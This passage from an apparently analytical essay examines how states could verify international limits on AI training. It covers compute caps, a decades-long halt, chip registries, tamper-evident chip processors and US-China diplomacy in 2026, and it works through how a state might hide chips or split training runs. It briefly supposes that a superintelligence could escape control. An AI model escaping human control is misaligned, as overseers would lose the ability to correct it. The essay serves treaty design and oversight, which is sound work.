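| 10^29 FLOP | 7.9 million | 96% |
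| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 99.96% |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's proposed halt) | 79 | 99.99996% |

A high cap is much easier to verify than a low one because cheating is harder to hide, but it also allows more dangerous models.

How much a violation matters also depends on whether the cap rises over time. If the parties triple the cap every year, a secret run three times the legal size puts the cheater about a year ahead. Under a fixed cap, the other parties can't catch up without abandoning the agreement. An agreement with a rising cap can therefore tolerate small violations that would be serious under a fixed one.

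### A halt

A halt needs the most complete coverage, partly because the one Scher and colleagues propose might have to last for decades. If the chance of someone secretly building a dangerous system were 2% each year, it would be 33% over 20 years. The risk from missed incident reports doesn't accumulate in this way.

The halt also stops the legal developers who might otherwise stay ahead of a secret project. A project that succeeded in a country that never joined would be just as dangerous as one in a member state, so the halt must cover nearly all states as well as nearly all chips. Forbidden research can also begin on a single machine, so knowing about every large data centre in the world would not be enough.

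The strongest reply is that a cheater could break the rule without building anything dangerous. If a dangerous model took 10^27 FLOP, MIRI's cap of 10^24 would leave a thousandfold margin. A cheater with 79 hidden chips could exceed the cap in a year but would need 79,000 to reach the danger level in that time. The agreement could therefore tolerate many undetected small clusters at first. If training efficiency tripled every year, the margin would last a little over six years. The danger level is also a guess, so governments couldn't be sure how much of the margin remained.

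A leaky halt might also be better than no halt. Suppose a government expects an open race to end with somebody building superintelligence, and thinks it has a 70% chance of getting there first. Under a leaky halt, it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will build superintelligence in secret and a 90% chance that nobody will build it. If the government fears that any superintelligence would escape control, the halt cuts the danger from near certainty to 10%. If it mainly wants to beat its rival, the halt reduces its chance of losing from 30% to 10% but takes away its 70% chance of winning.

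The people who most fear superintelligence have good reason to want complete verification, but they also have the strongest reason to accept a halt without it. Governments that care more about winning the AI race are likely to demand more assurance before they join.

### What could states verify, and by when?

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them in 2025 and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

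| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
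| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling is easy to verify because members can see how a joint institution uses what they contribute. Harack and colleagues compare pooling to the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt with industries vital to its members' security.

Advance warning, safety rules and a shared cap would all depend on checking what data centres compute, so none is feasible yet, but all three could be within five years. This estimate is fairly cautious about technology, since it assumes that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of speed, that algorithms may improve fast, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may need to cover. It is less cautious about politics, because the five years begin only when governments make a serious effort, so a start in 2028 would move the date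 to 2033.

Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. In 2024 they thought that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if the agreements were needed very soon. Yet they also wrote that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Both statements can be true because giving inspectors access can often replace technology. Inspectors who may enter a data centre and count its chips don't need chips that report their own location. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will want to protect their secrets, which rules out much of that access. How soon states could verify an agreement therefore depends partly on how much access they are willing to allow.

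Scher and Thiergart also reach different verdicts for different verification aims. Inspectors could start locating chips immediately, but confirming that known chips aren't doing a large training run looks difficult, since a cheater could disguise the work or divide it. A secure processor attached to each AI chip might help. It could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips the chip communicates with. The processor would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

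In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which starts with how governments can turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. "Our companies develop AI safely" is too vague to verify, but "this data centre did no training run above 10^26 FLOP in March" is specific enough. The researchers divide verification methods into those based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. They say that some are more mature than others, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

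### Should states start with partial checks?

A first agreement could cover only the largest developers and the newest chips. Harack and colleagues note that exempting less powerful hardware would leave a significant share of AI work unregulated, at least at first, but would make an agreement much easier to carry out. The largest developers are the most likely to produce the next dangerous capability, so this limited coverage could still give some early warning.

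Inspectors would gain experience, and engineers would learn which equipment fails outside the laboratory. Some of the work takes years, however urgent it becomes. Scher and Thiergart list projects that states must start early, including data centres that both rivals trust, chips that can run models but not train them, and better protection against the theft of models. IFP recommends that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification, so that governments can choose a stricter agreement later.

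The best argument for starting a chip registry early may be the growth in the number of chips. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a registry that records every new chip from January 2027 would cover about 94% of the total by the end of 2029, even if inspectors never found any older chips. A registry that started a year later would cover only 85%, because the unregistered stock would be 2.6 times as large.

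The case against partial checks is that they delay stricter rules. If efficiency triples each year, the computing needed for a dangerous model falls 27-fold over a three-year trial period. The secret project in the earlier example, with 500,000 chips, had one-sixteenth of the computing it needed, so it would have enough by the time stricter rules began. Governments might also present the weak agreement as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

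During a trial period, potential cheaters also learn that stricter rules are coming. Suppose a country installs 5 million H100-equivalents a year and diverts 2% of them while the checks are still loose. After three years it has hidden 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its officials will also have learned how inspectors choose sites and which discrepancies they ignore.

These objections are more serious for some first steps than for others. A trial limited to reviewing declared work would do nothing to stop a state from hiding chips. A registry of new chips would make hiding them harder from the first day, and states can't go back and watch chips leave the factory. If governments can manage only one step now, registering new chips is probably the best choice. Once the equipment is ready, they could add checks on what the chips do.

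### Where does current diplomacy stand?

None of the arrangements the United States and China have announced so far includes published verification measures. Most of these arrangements are near the top of the ranking, where the lack of such measures matters least.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits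 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a step towards shared safety rules, but neither country would have to follow the other's practices.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller structure than a simple hotline, modelled partly on an existing forum where the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would work in separate groups, and the two sides would review incidents together. These reviews could expose a false report, which a hotline alone can't do.

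The November meeting in Shenzhen produced a more ambitious promise. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The promise's scope is also uncertain, because Bessent refers to both "any military decisions" and major operations in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese state news agency quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain under human control.

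This promise belongs with the AI weapons in the Oxford researchers' table, where verification is very limited. A foreign government can't easily tell whether a person approved an attack, or did more than press a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An army could then formally keep its promise while a machine in effect made the decisions.

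Trump also said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, so the guardrails can't yet be ranked.

The White House accord with six American technology companies, signed in September, includes some outside checking. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is between the US government and American companies, so it would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials could see the auditors' findings and had reason to believe them.

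Observers disagree about how far the dialogue with China could go. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that binding agreements with real consequences are probably impossible for now, and that the two countries should work on AI safety in parallel. Neither would then depend on the other's promises, so there would be nothing to verify. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who hopes the two governments might define red lines for AI in areas such as cyber operations and biosecurity. Brookings considers even that too ambitious for the next phase and recommends that technical experts meet often, without bargaining over concessions.

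IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Technical experts from both countries could start much smaller, for example by trying to defeat each other's monitoring equipment on a few test chips. Neither government would have to limit its AI development or let inspectors into a working data centre.
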